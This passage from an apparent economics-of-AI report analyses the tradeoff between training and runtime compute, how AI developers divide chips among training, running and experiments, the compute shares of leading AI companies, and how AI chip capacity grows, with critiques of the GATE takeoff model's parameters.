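Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, repeated and extended this experiment for Epoch AI. They found that the slope changes with the standard of play. Among weak players, making up for a tenfold cut in training compute took about 40 times the runtime compute, an m of 1.6. Among strong players, making up for a 40-fold cut took 13 times the runtime compute, an m of about 0.7. Close to perfect play, the tradeoff disappeared, because players needed both a large network and a deep search. A single value of m is therefore at best an average across standards of play.

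### Pruning and repeated sampling

Villalobos and Atkinson also studied methods used on other kinds of models. In pruning, developers remove the weights closest to zero and retrain the rest, often several times. If they remove 20% of the remaining weights in each round until a tenth are left, the process takes about 4.5 times the original training compute and cuts runtime compute to about a tenth. In repeated sampling, a model produces many answers and a person or program selects the best. The table shows the largest changes in compute that each method allowed at equal performance.

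| Method | Tested on | Training compute | Runtime compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more training data | Language | 16-fold | 5-fold |
| Pruning | Image recognition | about 10-fold | about 10-fold |
| Tree search | Hex | 40-fold | 40-fold |
| Repeated sampling, ten answers submitted | Programming contests | 10-fold | 28-fold |
| Repeated sampling, every answer checked | Programming contests | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

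The first two methods use more training compute to save runtime compute, while repeated sampling does the reverse. The largest changes in training and runtime compute don't always occur at the same level of performance, so one can't always read m directly from a row.

Developers can combine methods, but the combined saving is rarely as large as the separate savings together. For instance, pruning a model and training a smaller one on more data both reduce the number of weights, so using one leaves less for the other to save. Villalobos and Atkinson expected that on most language tasks, developers could cut training compute by a factor of about ten by using 10 to 100 times the runtime compute. For tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or break down into easier parts, they expected a factor of about 100 for 100 to 1,000 times the runtime compute. Only tasks with answers that are easy to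 check seemed to allow much larger savings.

### Recognising a right answer

The last two rows of the table differ so much because repeated sampling, like retrying a failed task, needs an easy way to recognise success. Suppose a large model solves a problem half the time and a small one only 5% of the time. If its attempts are independent, the small model has about a 51% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 14 attempts. A programmer who can test all 14 programs can find any that work. Someone who has to pick one of 14 business plans at random still has only a 5% chance of choosing a good one.

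The programming results come from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that could write a very large number of programs for each contest problem. When every program could be tested, performance kept improving as the system wrote more of them. When a filter had to choose ten programs to submit, performance levelled off because the filter sometimes discarded correct ones. Another model's performance on a set of maths problems levelled off even when every answer was checked.

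The million-fold figure is also an extrapolation over twice the range of the data, and Villalobos and Atkinson have low confidence in it. They doubt that many economically important tasks have answers this easy to check, though they mention hacking and chip design as possible exceptions.

### Reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, the first of a new kind of model that spends much more runtime compute on a question. Developers train these reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Before answering, the models learn to write out a long chain of reasoning in which they can notice and correct mistakes. This makes extra runtime compute useful even when no outside program can check the answer. But a model generates its reasoning one token after another, so 30 times as many tokens take roughly 30 times as long, whereas a developer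 can run 30 separate attempts in parallel.

Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* estimates how much of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7's improvement over an earlier model comes from longer reasoning. Ord assumes that the earlier model was Sonnet 3.7's starting point. He fits a line to Sonnet 3.7's scores at different lengths of reasoning and uses it to estimate its score at the earlier model's length. On hard maths problems, Sonnet 3.7 would have scored 6 percentage points higher than the earlier model with the same number of tokens. Using up to 30 times as many tokens added another 28 points. The corresponding gains were 9 and 15 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 4 and 45 points on competition maths.

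By this measure, longer reasoning accounts for 63 to 92% of the improvement. The division is somewhat artificial, because the model learned in training to use so many tokens. Still, getting the full improvement requires generating those tokens every time the model is used.

Reinforcement learning also complicates the meaning of m. OpenAI's charts for o1 show that 100 times the runtime compute raised its score on a maths competition from about 20% to 80%. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord notes that 100 times the reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times the runtime compute takes 10,000 times the reinforcement learning, which corresponds to an m of 0.5.

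For earlier forms of training, Ord estimates that 1,000 times the runtime compute is worth about 100 times the training, which gives an m of 1.5. He credits this estimate to both Andy Jones and Villalobos and Atkinson, but Jones's ratio, 15 times the runtime compute for 10 times the training, would imply only about 225 times the runtime compute for 100 times the training. GATE has a single figure for training compute, so it doesn't separate the two kinds of training.

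Epoch AI considers Ord's evidence on reinforcement learning thin because it rests on slopes read from a few points on a company's charts, and better methods can change the slope. In one smaller experiment that Epoch AI cites, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one. The charts also reveal little about how efficiently the models reason. According to Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, they can't show whether o1 does better than brute-force sampling, because both produce nearly straight lines when compute is on a logarithmic scale.

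### A comparison on science questions

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a more recent estimate that covers many models. Ruiloba Portilla did the work during a fellowship with the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He grouped published test results by training compute and by the number of tokens the models used, then averaged the ten highest scores in each group. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million.

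Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is about 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. That ratio of 14 is close to the 15 in Hex, though the agreement may be a coincidence. Training compute is an estimate for most closed models. The groups also mix models from different dates, so some of the difference may reflect better algorithms.

The comparison also counts tokens rather than operations. By the square-root rule, a tenfold cut in training compute would reduce the compute per token by a factor of about 3.2, so 14 times the tokens would take only about 4.5 times the compute. This would make m about 0.7, rather than the roughly 1.2 it would be if the compute per token stayed the same.

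The ratio also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger one took about nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. These results come from only two settings per model, but they suggest that extra runtime compute does less to close the gap between models on harder tasks, which matter most in models of takeoff.

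### GATE's slope and its limit

Most of these measurements put m between 0.7 and 1.6. *GATE* cites a range of 1 to 2 and uses 2. That value fits repeated sampling with every answer checked, where a million times the runtime compute replaces 1,000 times the training compute. For most other methods, it overstates how much runtime compute is needed to make up for less training. With an m of 1.2, a tenfold shortfall in training compute would multiply the runtime compute for a task by 16, rather than by 100.

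GATE's default limit of 100,000 on the runtime multiplier looks too generous for most tasks. Epoch AI started from the finding that developers could usefully raise runtime compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000,000, depending on the task, and chose 10,000 as a central value. It then raised this tenfold because GATE measures the multiplier from a model that developers have already optimized to use as little runtime compute as possible. Developers can use more compute by undoing that optimization before they turn to longer reasoning or repeated sampling.

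The extra factor of ten is reasonable, but the central value of four is harder to defend. The upper end of the range applies only to tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Villalobos and Atkinson expected one to three factors of ten for other tasks. Adding the extra factor of ten gives a limit of 100 to 10,000 for most tasks. A separate limit for each kind of task would fit the evidence better than a single limit for the whole economy.

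Developments since 2023 may have raised these limits. OpenAI showed o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model, and still improving on a set of abstract puzzles. But this compares different models, so it doesn't measure how much extra runtime compute a single model can use before it stops improving. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the number of tokens models can use before their scores stop improving has mostly grown over time, but that scores still level off in every period he examines.

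The limit and the slope also need to be changed together. With GATE's defaults, a model can make up for a shortfall in training compute of up to 316-fold, which is within the range of 100 to 1,000 that Villalobos and Atkinson thought possible by combining methods. Lowering the slope, m, to 1.2 while leaving the limit at 100,000 would raise this to nearly 15,000-fold, and lowering the limit to 1,000 as well would bring it back to 316. The default slope and limit both seem too high, but their effects on which tasks AI can do largely cancel out. However, making up for the 316-fold shortfall multiplies the runtime compute each AI worker needs by 100,000 with the defaults, compared with 1,000 with the lower values.

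Lowering only the limit, from 100,000 to 1,000, would instead delay automation. A model could then make up for only a 32-fold shortfall in training compute, so training runs would have to be ten times larger before AI could take on its first new task. At the growth rate GATE uses as a rule of thumb, that would take two more years.

### Whether the cost lasts

Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how much the shift towards runtime compute will slow AI progress. Ord begins by noting that reinforcement learning at first used little compute compared with the rest of training, so scaling it up added little to the total. If it accounts for 1% of the total, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9%. By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for all its earlier training. From there, another tenfold increase multiplies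 the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten.

In November 2025, Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from this source before it became too expensive. Further progress would then have to come mainly from longer reasoning, which developers pay for each time the model is used.

Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps and that users pay for those steps every time. It replies that the burden is temporary because the cost of any given capability falls 5- to 10-fold each year. An AI that first manages to copy the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000 might do it for $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that. Distillation and new chips lower the cost, and developers can teach models to reason more briefly. But Epoch AI expects that models below a certain size can't be good general agents however they are trained, so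 the decline may slow.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a different objection, that an AI's cost relative to a person's doesn't change if it uses ten times as many tokens on a job that takes the person ten times as long. On this view, a task's total cost is a poor measure of the burden of runtime compute, and the shift to runtime compute makes AI less competitive only if the performance gains come from raising the AI's cost as a share of the human cost.

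Ord and Epoch AI partly describe different things. Ord is concerned with the newest capabilities, which may always be expensive, while Epoch AI tracks how the cost of each capability falls after it appears. If a new capability costs 100 times as much as a human worker, it would take two to three years to reach the human cost at Epoch AI's rates. At the 40% annual decline that Zhu found in token prices, it would take nine years, though that rate leaves out any savings from using fewer tokens.

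A takeoff model can therefore plausibly include a delay of a few years between the first demonstration of a capability and its widespread use. Ord's stronger conclusion, that cost will persistently hold AI back, is true only if the initial cost of each new capability, relative to human labour, keeps rising faster than costs fall.

### Few workers at first

The tradeoff lets AI do a task sooner, but with far fewer digital workers. In the earlier example, the chips used for a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP could afterwards run 5.5 million digital workers. Suppose a task needs a run of this size, but the developer has only enough chips for a run a tenth as large. If m is 2, each worker needs 100 times as much compute to make up for the smaller run. With a tenth as many chips, the developer can then run only 5,500 workers.

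If the training run is too small by a factor of s, the number of workers its chips can run falls by a factor of s^(1 + m). The table assumes that training always takes 100 days.

| Training compute | Workers if m is 2 | Workers if m is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ (large enough) | 5.5 million | 5.5 million |
| 10²⁷ | 5,500 | 35,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 5 or 6 | 220 |
| 3.2 × 10²⁵ | fewer than one | 17 |

The last row shows a 316-fold shortfall, the largest that GATE allows by default. AI can already do the task in principle, but all the chips used for training couldn't run one digital worker. A developer could rent other chips, but not enough to make up for a factor of many millions. As training runs grow, the penalty shrinks, and the number of workers increases much faster than the number of chips.

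Forethought's essay similarly argues that if developers reach human-level AI by using 100 times as much runtime compute, they can run only 1% as many copies as they could of an equally capable model that didn't need the extra compute. The first such systems might cost more than the people they could replace. Ord suggests that researchers could then study these systems, and political leaders could see them demonstrated, before they changed the economy.

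Even a small number of AI workers that are expensive to run could matter if their developers used them for AI research. Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to sell models that are cheap to run and keep more capable, costlier versions for themselves or a few customers. A few thousand digital researchers would add little to an economy of billions of workers, but they could outnumber the people who develop the next model.

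## How chips are divided between training and running

A developer can divide a fixed stock of chips between running models, which adds digital workers immediately, and training better ones. Training adds no workers at first, but a better model can take on new tasks or do existing ones with less runtime compute per worker.

### The best split

Suppose all the work is of one kind, and that training and runtime compute can replace each other at the tradeoff slope m. Running twice as many copies of a model does twice as much work, and ten times the training compute cuts the runtime compute per unit of work by a factor of 10^m. The amount of work W is then proportional to

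I × T^m,

where T is the training compute and I is all the runtime compute the model uses over its life. If training gets a share s of the total compute C, then

W ∝ (1 − s) × s^m × C^(1 + m).

Raising s by a small amount increases W in proportion to m/s, because the model improves, and reduces it in proportion to 1/(1 − s), because fewer copies run. At the best split the two effects cancel, which gives

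s = m/(1 + m).

Training should get half of the compute if m is 1, and two thirds if m is 2. The table shows how much work a developer gets from other splits, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Tradeoff slope m | Best training share | 10% to training | 25% to training | 50% to training | 90% to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 41% | 57% | 90% | 97% | 29% |
| 1 | 50% | 36% | 75% | 100% | 36% |
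| 1.2 | 55% | 26% | 65% | 99% | 40% |
| 2 | 67% | 6% | 32% | 84% | 55% |

A developer who doesn't know m can safely split chips evenly, which loses at most 16% of the work in any of these cases, while very uneven splits lose far more.

Erdil makes a similar case in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, but asks how to reach a given performance with the least compute. If m is 1, a developer who uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for running could use 10 for each instead. Users would notice no difference, and total compute would fall from 101 units to 20. If m is 2 and the developer uses 150 units for each, using about 26% more for training and 37% less for running cuts the total from 300 to 283. If the developer starts with 200 for training and 100 for running, the same change raises the total from 300 to 315. For the best amounts for training and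 running to differ by a factor of ten or more, m would have to be below 0.1 or above 10, and no measured value is close to either.

The essay starts by noting that running OpenAI's models for a year happened to take about as much compute as training one model. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said that it generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers were training models on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in running.

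### Where the rule stops working

The tradeoff only has to hold near the split a developer is considering, so m can change elsewhere without affecting the rule. But the rule fails when more training no longer reduces the compute needed to do the work. For example, training beyond 10²⁷ FLOP might not improve a model at a particular task. If m is 1 and the developer has 10²⁷ FLOP in total, half should go to training. With 10²⁸ FLOP, the rule would again give half, but any training above 10²⁷ FLOP would be wasted, so the best share is 10%. That share keeps falling as the budget grows, unless there are harder tasks for a larger model to do.

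Developers also have to choose the size of a training run before they know how much customers will use the model. Epoch AI adds that chips get cheaper, so a FLOP of running next year costs less than a FLOP of training now, and that slow memory may hold back running more than training. These complications shift the best split, but probably by less than a factor of ten.

In *GATE*, the planner chooses for all future years at once, so it doesn't follow the rule. At each moment it decides how much compute to add to the largest training run, and it uses the rest to run digital workers. Compute added to the run stays there permanently, so training is an investment. The planner gives up some work now so that in every later year digital workers can do a wider range of tasks or need less compute to run.

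At the start of the simulation, this investment barely reduces output. With GATE's default values, moving half of the initial 10²⁸ FLOP a year from running to training would halve the 3.7 trillion digital workers. Output would fall by only about 0.02%, or some $20 billion a year, because the workers do far more of the easy tasks than anyone needs. After one year, the largest training run would be about 100 times larger. Later, once the largest run exceeds 3 × 10³⁶ effective FLOP, AI can do every task with the minimum runtime compute, and the best training share is zero. A training share fixed at m/(1 + m) would therefore be too low at first and too high at the end.

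### Train once, deploy many

In the formula for W, total compute has an exponent of 1 + m, so doubling it more than doubles the work. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. Epoch AI illustrates it in *Train once, deploy many* with four models, assuming that m is 1.

| Model | Training compute | Runtime compute | Total | Work done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
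| B | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 |
| C | 2 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 |
| D | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 4 |

Model B is model A with twice as many copies. Model C runs on as many chips as A, but better training makes each chip twice as productive. Model D has both advantages and does four times the work of A with twice the compute. It would do 3.2 times the work if m were 0.7, and eight times the work if m were 2.

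A human workforce lacks this source of increasing returns because people can't be copied. Human economies do get increasing returns from research, because everyone can use a new idea. An economy of AI workers would have both sources.

The gains can't continue forever. If N chips could always produce more than N times as many tokens as one chip, a large enough stock would produce tokens using less than one FLOP each, which is impossible. Epoch AI therefore restricts the argument to training runs below some size, which depends on the task. In GATE, for instance, training can reduce the runtime compute a task needs only while the largest run grows from 1/316 of the required size to the full size, or a little over eight doublings. After that, doubling the number of chips only doubles the number of workers they can run.

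Output can also grow less than work does. In the earlier example of design and assembly, with an elasticity of one half, quadrupling the design work raises output by only 60%.

Epoch AI also describes a toy economy in which AI makes only chips. Half of the chips train models, half run them, m is 1, and every new chip goes back into production. If the stock initially grows at a rate of 50% a year, it becomes infinite after about 3.1 years under Epoch AI's equations, because each doubling speeds up the next. The example assumes that chips never wear out and the tradeoff never ends, so it shows only the direction in which increasing returns push growth.

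### Experiments are a third use

Developers also use chips for research. They test ideas on small models, generate training data, and train models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of research and development (R&D) compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai are much smaller Chinese developers that had to publish their accounts when they went public.

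These shares are uncertain. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour, which gives a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even the highest figure is less than a quarter of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model and would be about 12% without it. The shares also measure spending. The final run's share of operations is probably higher, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

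Companies behind the leaders might need fewer experiments because they can copy what works. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea and Z.ai's doesn't, but Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to tell.

The earlier calculation can include experiments. If E is the compute used for them and the work done is proportional to I × T^m × E^e, the work is greatest when compute for running, training and experiments is in the ratio 1 : m : e. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on running models, $0.5 billion on final training runs and $4.5 billion on other R&D. If that split had maximised the work its models did in 2024, m would be about 0.3 and e about 2.5, so doubling the experiments alone would have multiplied the work almost sixfold. OpenAI was more plausibly paying for future models, since what researchers learn from an experiment can improve every model they train afterwards.

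In GATE, where the planner pays for research with money, experiments never take chips away from training or running.

### Can AI researchers replace experiments?

Once AI systems do research, they and their experiments need the same chips. At the token-based estimate of 0.2 of an H100 per digital worker, an experiment on 1,000 H100s uses chips that could otherwise run 5,000 AI researchers. Whether a developer should run the experiment depends on how well more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Careful researchers can choose better experiments or learn more from small ones, but at some point they may have to test an idea at full scale.

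Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether AI could improve its own algorithms at an explosive rate while the number of chips stayed fixed. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. The paper treats research effort as a combination of compute and labour, and tries to measure the elasticity of substitution σ, which is how easily one can replace the other.

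If σ is below one, the shortage of experiments limits research progress. With an elasticity of one half and equal weights, even unlimited researchers could at most double research effort, just as unlimited design could at most double output in the earlier example. Growth would then be explosive only if each improvement made the next one easier to find, and by enough that human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible. If σ is above one, AI researchers can make up for the fixed supply of experiments. An explosion then depends on whether their growing number outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, which is uncertain.

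To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The data contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They assume that each company chose the cheapest mix of compute and staff. If wages double relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2. This method gives an estimate of 2.58, which would make compute and labour good substitutes.

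Their second method counts experiments instead of operations. Researchers may need to test ideas on models close in size to the largest ones, so a fixed amount of compute allows fewer useful experiments as models grow. This method gives an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

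The estimates disagree because compute got cheaper relative to wages while large experiments got more expensive. For example, if the price of an operation falls to a tenth while the largest training run grows a thousandfold, an experiment on that scale costs 100 times as much. Meanwhile, the share of spending that went to labour fell. Economists infer that something is a good substitute if companies spend a larger share on it as it gets cheaper, but that companies can't easily do without it if the share rises as it gets more expensive.

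An earlier analysis, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), assumed an elasticity of exactly one, which lies between these estimates. In that case, companies would spend the same share of their research budgets on compute whatever its price.

The data are too weak to choose between the two methods. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, so the second method's estimate depends almost entirely on how staff numbers changed. The first method would count the enormous growth in training over this period as a response to cheaper compute, even though companies scaled up partly because investors gave them the money to do so.

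The estimate of 2.58 falls to 1.49 when only the years from 2020 are used, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as giving similar results, but a value below one, such as 0.89, would make compute and labour complements. The second method gives values near or below zero in every check.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario of very rapid progress, projects that the leading company will use 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% for generating training data, and only 5 to 10% for running its AI researchers. Even in this scenario, where AI takes over research, experiments use 3.5 to 7 times as much compute as the AI researchers.

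### What AI companies do

The table compares spending on R&D compute with spending on running models for users. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI and its comparison of the other three companies. For OpenAI in 2025, only a rough split is available, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's IPO filing, as analysed in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

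| Company and period | R&D compute | Running models for users | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | | | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | at most $3.0 billion | at least 66% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
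| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

For the larger companies, the R&D share is between half and three quarters, which is fairly close to the simple rule if all R&D counts as training. If only final training runs count, the rule is far off, because OpenAI spent less than a third as much on them in 2024 as on running its models. Total R&D spending can also grow while final runs get smaller. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's R&D spending was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, although GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

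Rapid growth can explain why the R&D share is often above half. Suppose m is 1, so each model should get as much compute for training as for running over its life, and suppose a company trains each model one year and runs it the next. If its runtime compute quadruples every year, this year's training should use four times as much compute as this year's running, or 80% of the total. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. When growth slows, the same reasoning implies that a larger share of chips should go to running models.

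Anthropic used chips for research even though, according to Tom's Hardware, it told investors that demand for its models consistently exceeded its supply of compute. The share of its compute spending that went to serving paying customers fell from 44% in the first half of 2025 to 27% in the first half of 2026. Its total spending on compute rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion over the same period, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* also reports.

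The accounts don't divide chips quite as the theory does. Anthropic's R&D figure includes its staff's use of Claude, which is runtime compute. Reinforcement learning also consists largely of running a model to produce answers that the developer scores. Staff use may grow quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the value of coding agents' work for OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling about every month.

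OpenAI's accounts have the opposite gap, because they leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that these chips might add about 25% to OpenAI's total. Including them would raise the share used to run models in 2025 from half to about 60%.

### How much of the world's compute the leading companies have

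GATE's planner can put any share of the world's AI compute into one training run, but real developers share it with rivals and many other users. The explorer estimates how much compute the five largest American developers were using in December 2025. It measures chips by their top speed at 8-bit arithmetic and converts them into the equivalent number of H100s (Epoch AI, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026).

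| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The central estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100 equivalents. By then manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s for AI, but companies need time to install them. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI therefore had 10 to 15% of the chips in operation, and the five developers together probably had less than half. Companies use much of the rest to recommend posts and advertisements, generate images, or run models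 from smaller developers.

If OpenAI still devoted about a tenth of its R&D compute to final training runs in 2025, those runs together used only 0.5 to 0.7% of the world's operating AI compute. This estimate is rough because it applies a 2024 share of spending to 2025 chips. It still suggests that one developer could make its largest run many times larger without waiting for more chips to be built, if it could outbid other users and connect enough chips.

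Competing developers also lose some of the increasing returns from copying, because each trains its own model. Splitting the chips equally among n developers reduces the total work done by a factor of n^m. If m is 1, five developers with a fifth of the chips each do, in total, a fifth as much work as one developer with all of them. This calculation leaves out the benefits of competition, and it overstates the loss once extra training no longer reduces the compute needed for the work. Still, a developer has a strong reason to seek a larger share of the world's chips.

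OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their share of the world's AI compute. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two start with a combined 20%, and their stock quadruples each year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, they can train larger models only as fast as the world's supply of chips grows, unless they run fewer digital workers and use the freed chips for training.

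## How the stock of digital workers grows

Companies add digital workers by buying chips, and each purchase adds more workers as chips and algorithms improve. *GATE* combines these effects in a single equation, called a law of motion, for the economy's effective compute C:

Ċ = C × (Ṡ/S) − δC + I × H × S.

A dot over a variable means its change per year. S is software efficiency, the number of effective FLOP per physical FLOP, and starts at one. H is hardware efficiency, the FLOP per year that a dollar's worth of new chips can perform. I is yearly spending on new chips, valued at list prices. The depreciation rate δ is the share of capacity lost each year, about 30%.

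The first term applies to the whole stock, because better algorithms let every installed chip do more work. The second removes part of the stock. In the third term, hardware efficiency affects only new purchases. An H100 bought in 2023 benefits from this year's software but not from this year's chip designs.

Dividing the equation by C gives the growth rate of effective compute, which equals the growth rate of software efficiency, plus new capacity as a share of existing capacity, minus the depreciation rate. The number of digital workers on a task grows at the same rate if the task's share of compute and its runtime requirement stay constant.

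If early discoveries are the easiest, the same research budget raises S and H by less later on. Both kinds of efficiency also have a ceiling. Suppose chips can become at most 100 times as efficient as they were at the start. Once they are ten times as efficient, halfway to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale, research yields half the growth it would without a ceiling.

### Two years of growth

A hypothetical company starts with 1,000 chips, each running ten digital workers. At the end of each year, it spends enough on new chips to buy 1,000 at the starting price. Software efficiency doubles every year, and chip performance per dollar rises by 40%. The 40% is close to the actual rate, since Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips sold rose 2.5-fold between early 2023 and the end of 2025, after inflation.

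Each row of the table adds one channel to those above it.

| Channel added | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | 10,000 | 7,000 | 4,900 |
| New chips of the original efficiency | 10,000 | 17,000 | 21,900 |
| Better hardware | 10,000 | 21,000 | 34,300 |
| Better software | 10,000 | 42,000 | 137,200 |

After two years, hardware efficiency has risen by 96%, but this adds only 57% to the number of workers because many of the chips are older. The same gain in software efficiency would add the full 96%. Software progress also outweighs depreciation in this example, so the digital workforce would grow by 40% a year even if the company never bought another chip.

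### Why money doesn't buy chips at a constant price

One company can usually buy twice as many chips for twice the money. The whole world can't, because manufacturers need more factories, equipment and trained staff to expand production. GATE represents this with adjustment costs that rise with the speed of expansion. If g is the new capacity bought in a year as a share of existing capacity, the average price, as a multiple of the list price, is

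((1 + a × g)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × g).

By default the exponent χ is 4 and the timescale a is two years.

| New capacity in a year, as a share of the stock | Average price | Price of the last unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times list price | 1.7 times |
| 30% | 2.3 times | 4.1 times |
| 50% | 3.8 times | 8 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 27 times |
| 200% | 39 times | 125 times |

Replacing the 30% of capacity that drops out each year therefore costs more than twice the list price. At list price, a year of spending at GATE's initial rate would buy 20 times the starting stock of compute, but with adjustment costs it buys only 1.3 times that stock. After depreciation, capacity grows at a rate of about 2.7-fold a year.

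That is close to recent experience, but only because GATE starts with a tenth of the estimated capacity of the world's AI chips. If it started with all of that capacity, the same spending would raise capacity by only about a quarter in a year, and twice the spending would raise it by about half. According to Epoch AI, the actual stock tripled in 2025, while performance per dollar kept rising. GATE's default adjustment costs therefore look much too steep when applied to the real stock of chips.

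The formula also has no minimum delay, so GATE's planner can always get more chips immediately by paying more. But a new semiconductor factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to build, by the estimate that *GATE* cites, and no amount of money can shorten that to a month.

### Memory and packaging

An AI chip needs advanced processors, fast memory placed next to them, and packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used more than 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor production. Manufacturers could in principle switch some processor production from phones to AI, but hardly any memory or packaging was left to switch.

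The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes nearly all leading AI chips, doesn't publish its packaging capacity. Outside estimates put it at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Based on the midpoints, capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025. Even when there is spare capacity, an order placed today can't add digital workers for roughly four months, because TSMC makes the processors about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about eight weeks before.

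Memory may have been the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Three companies make most of it, and they also supply the makers of phones, cars and game consoles, who had to pay more as AI companies bought up the supply. By May 2026, memory had grown to nearly two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Output of finished chips can grow only as fast as the supply of the scarcest component, so more spending may mostly raise that component's price until its makers expand production.

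### How fast capacity has grown

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that total AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, as Nvidia sold H100s to meet the demand that followed ChatGPT. Since 2024, quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI reported in October 2026. Recent purchases make up most of the stock, so if additions keep growing at that rate, the stock's growth will slow towards 2.5-fold a year too.

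Additions appear to have slowed further, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had not appeared in its sales figures by July 2026. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's TPU chips by its supplier Broadcom doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, although the number of chips rose by only about 65%.

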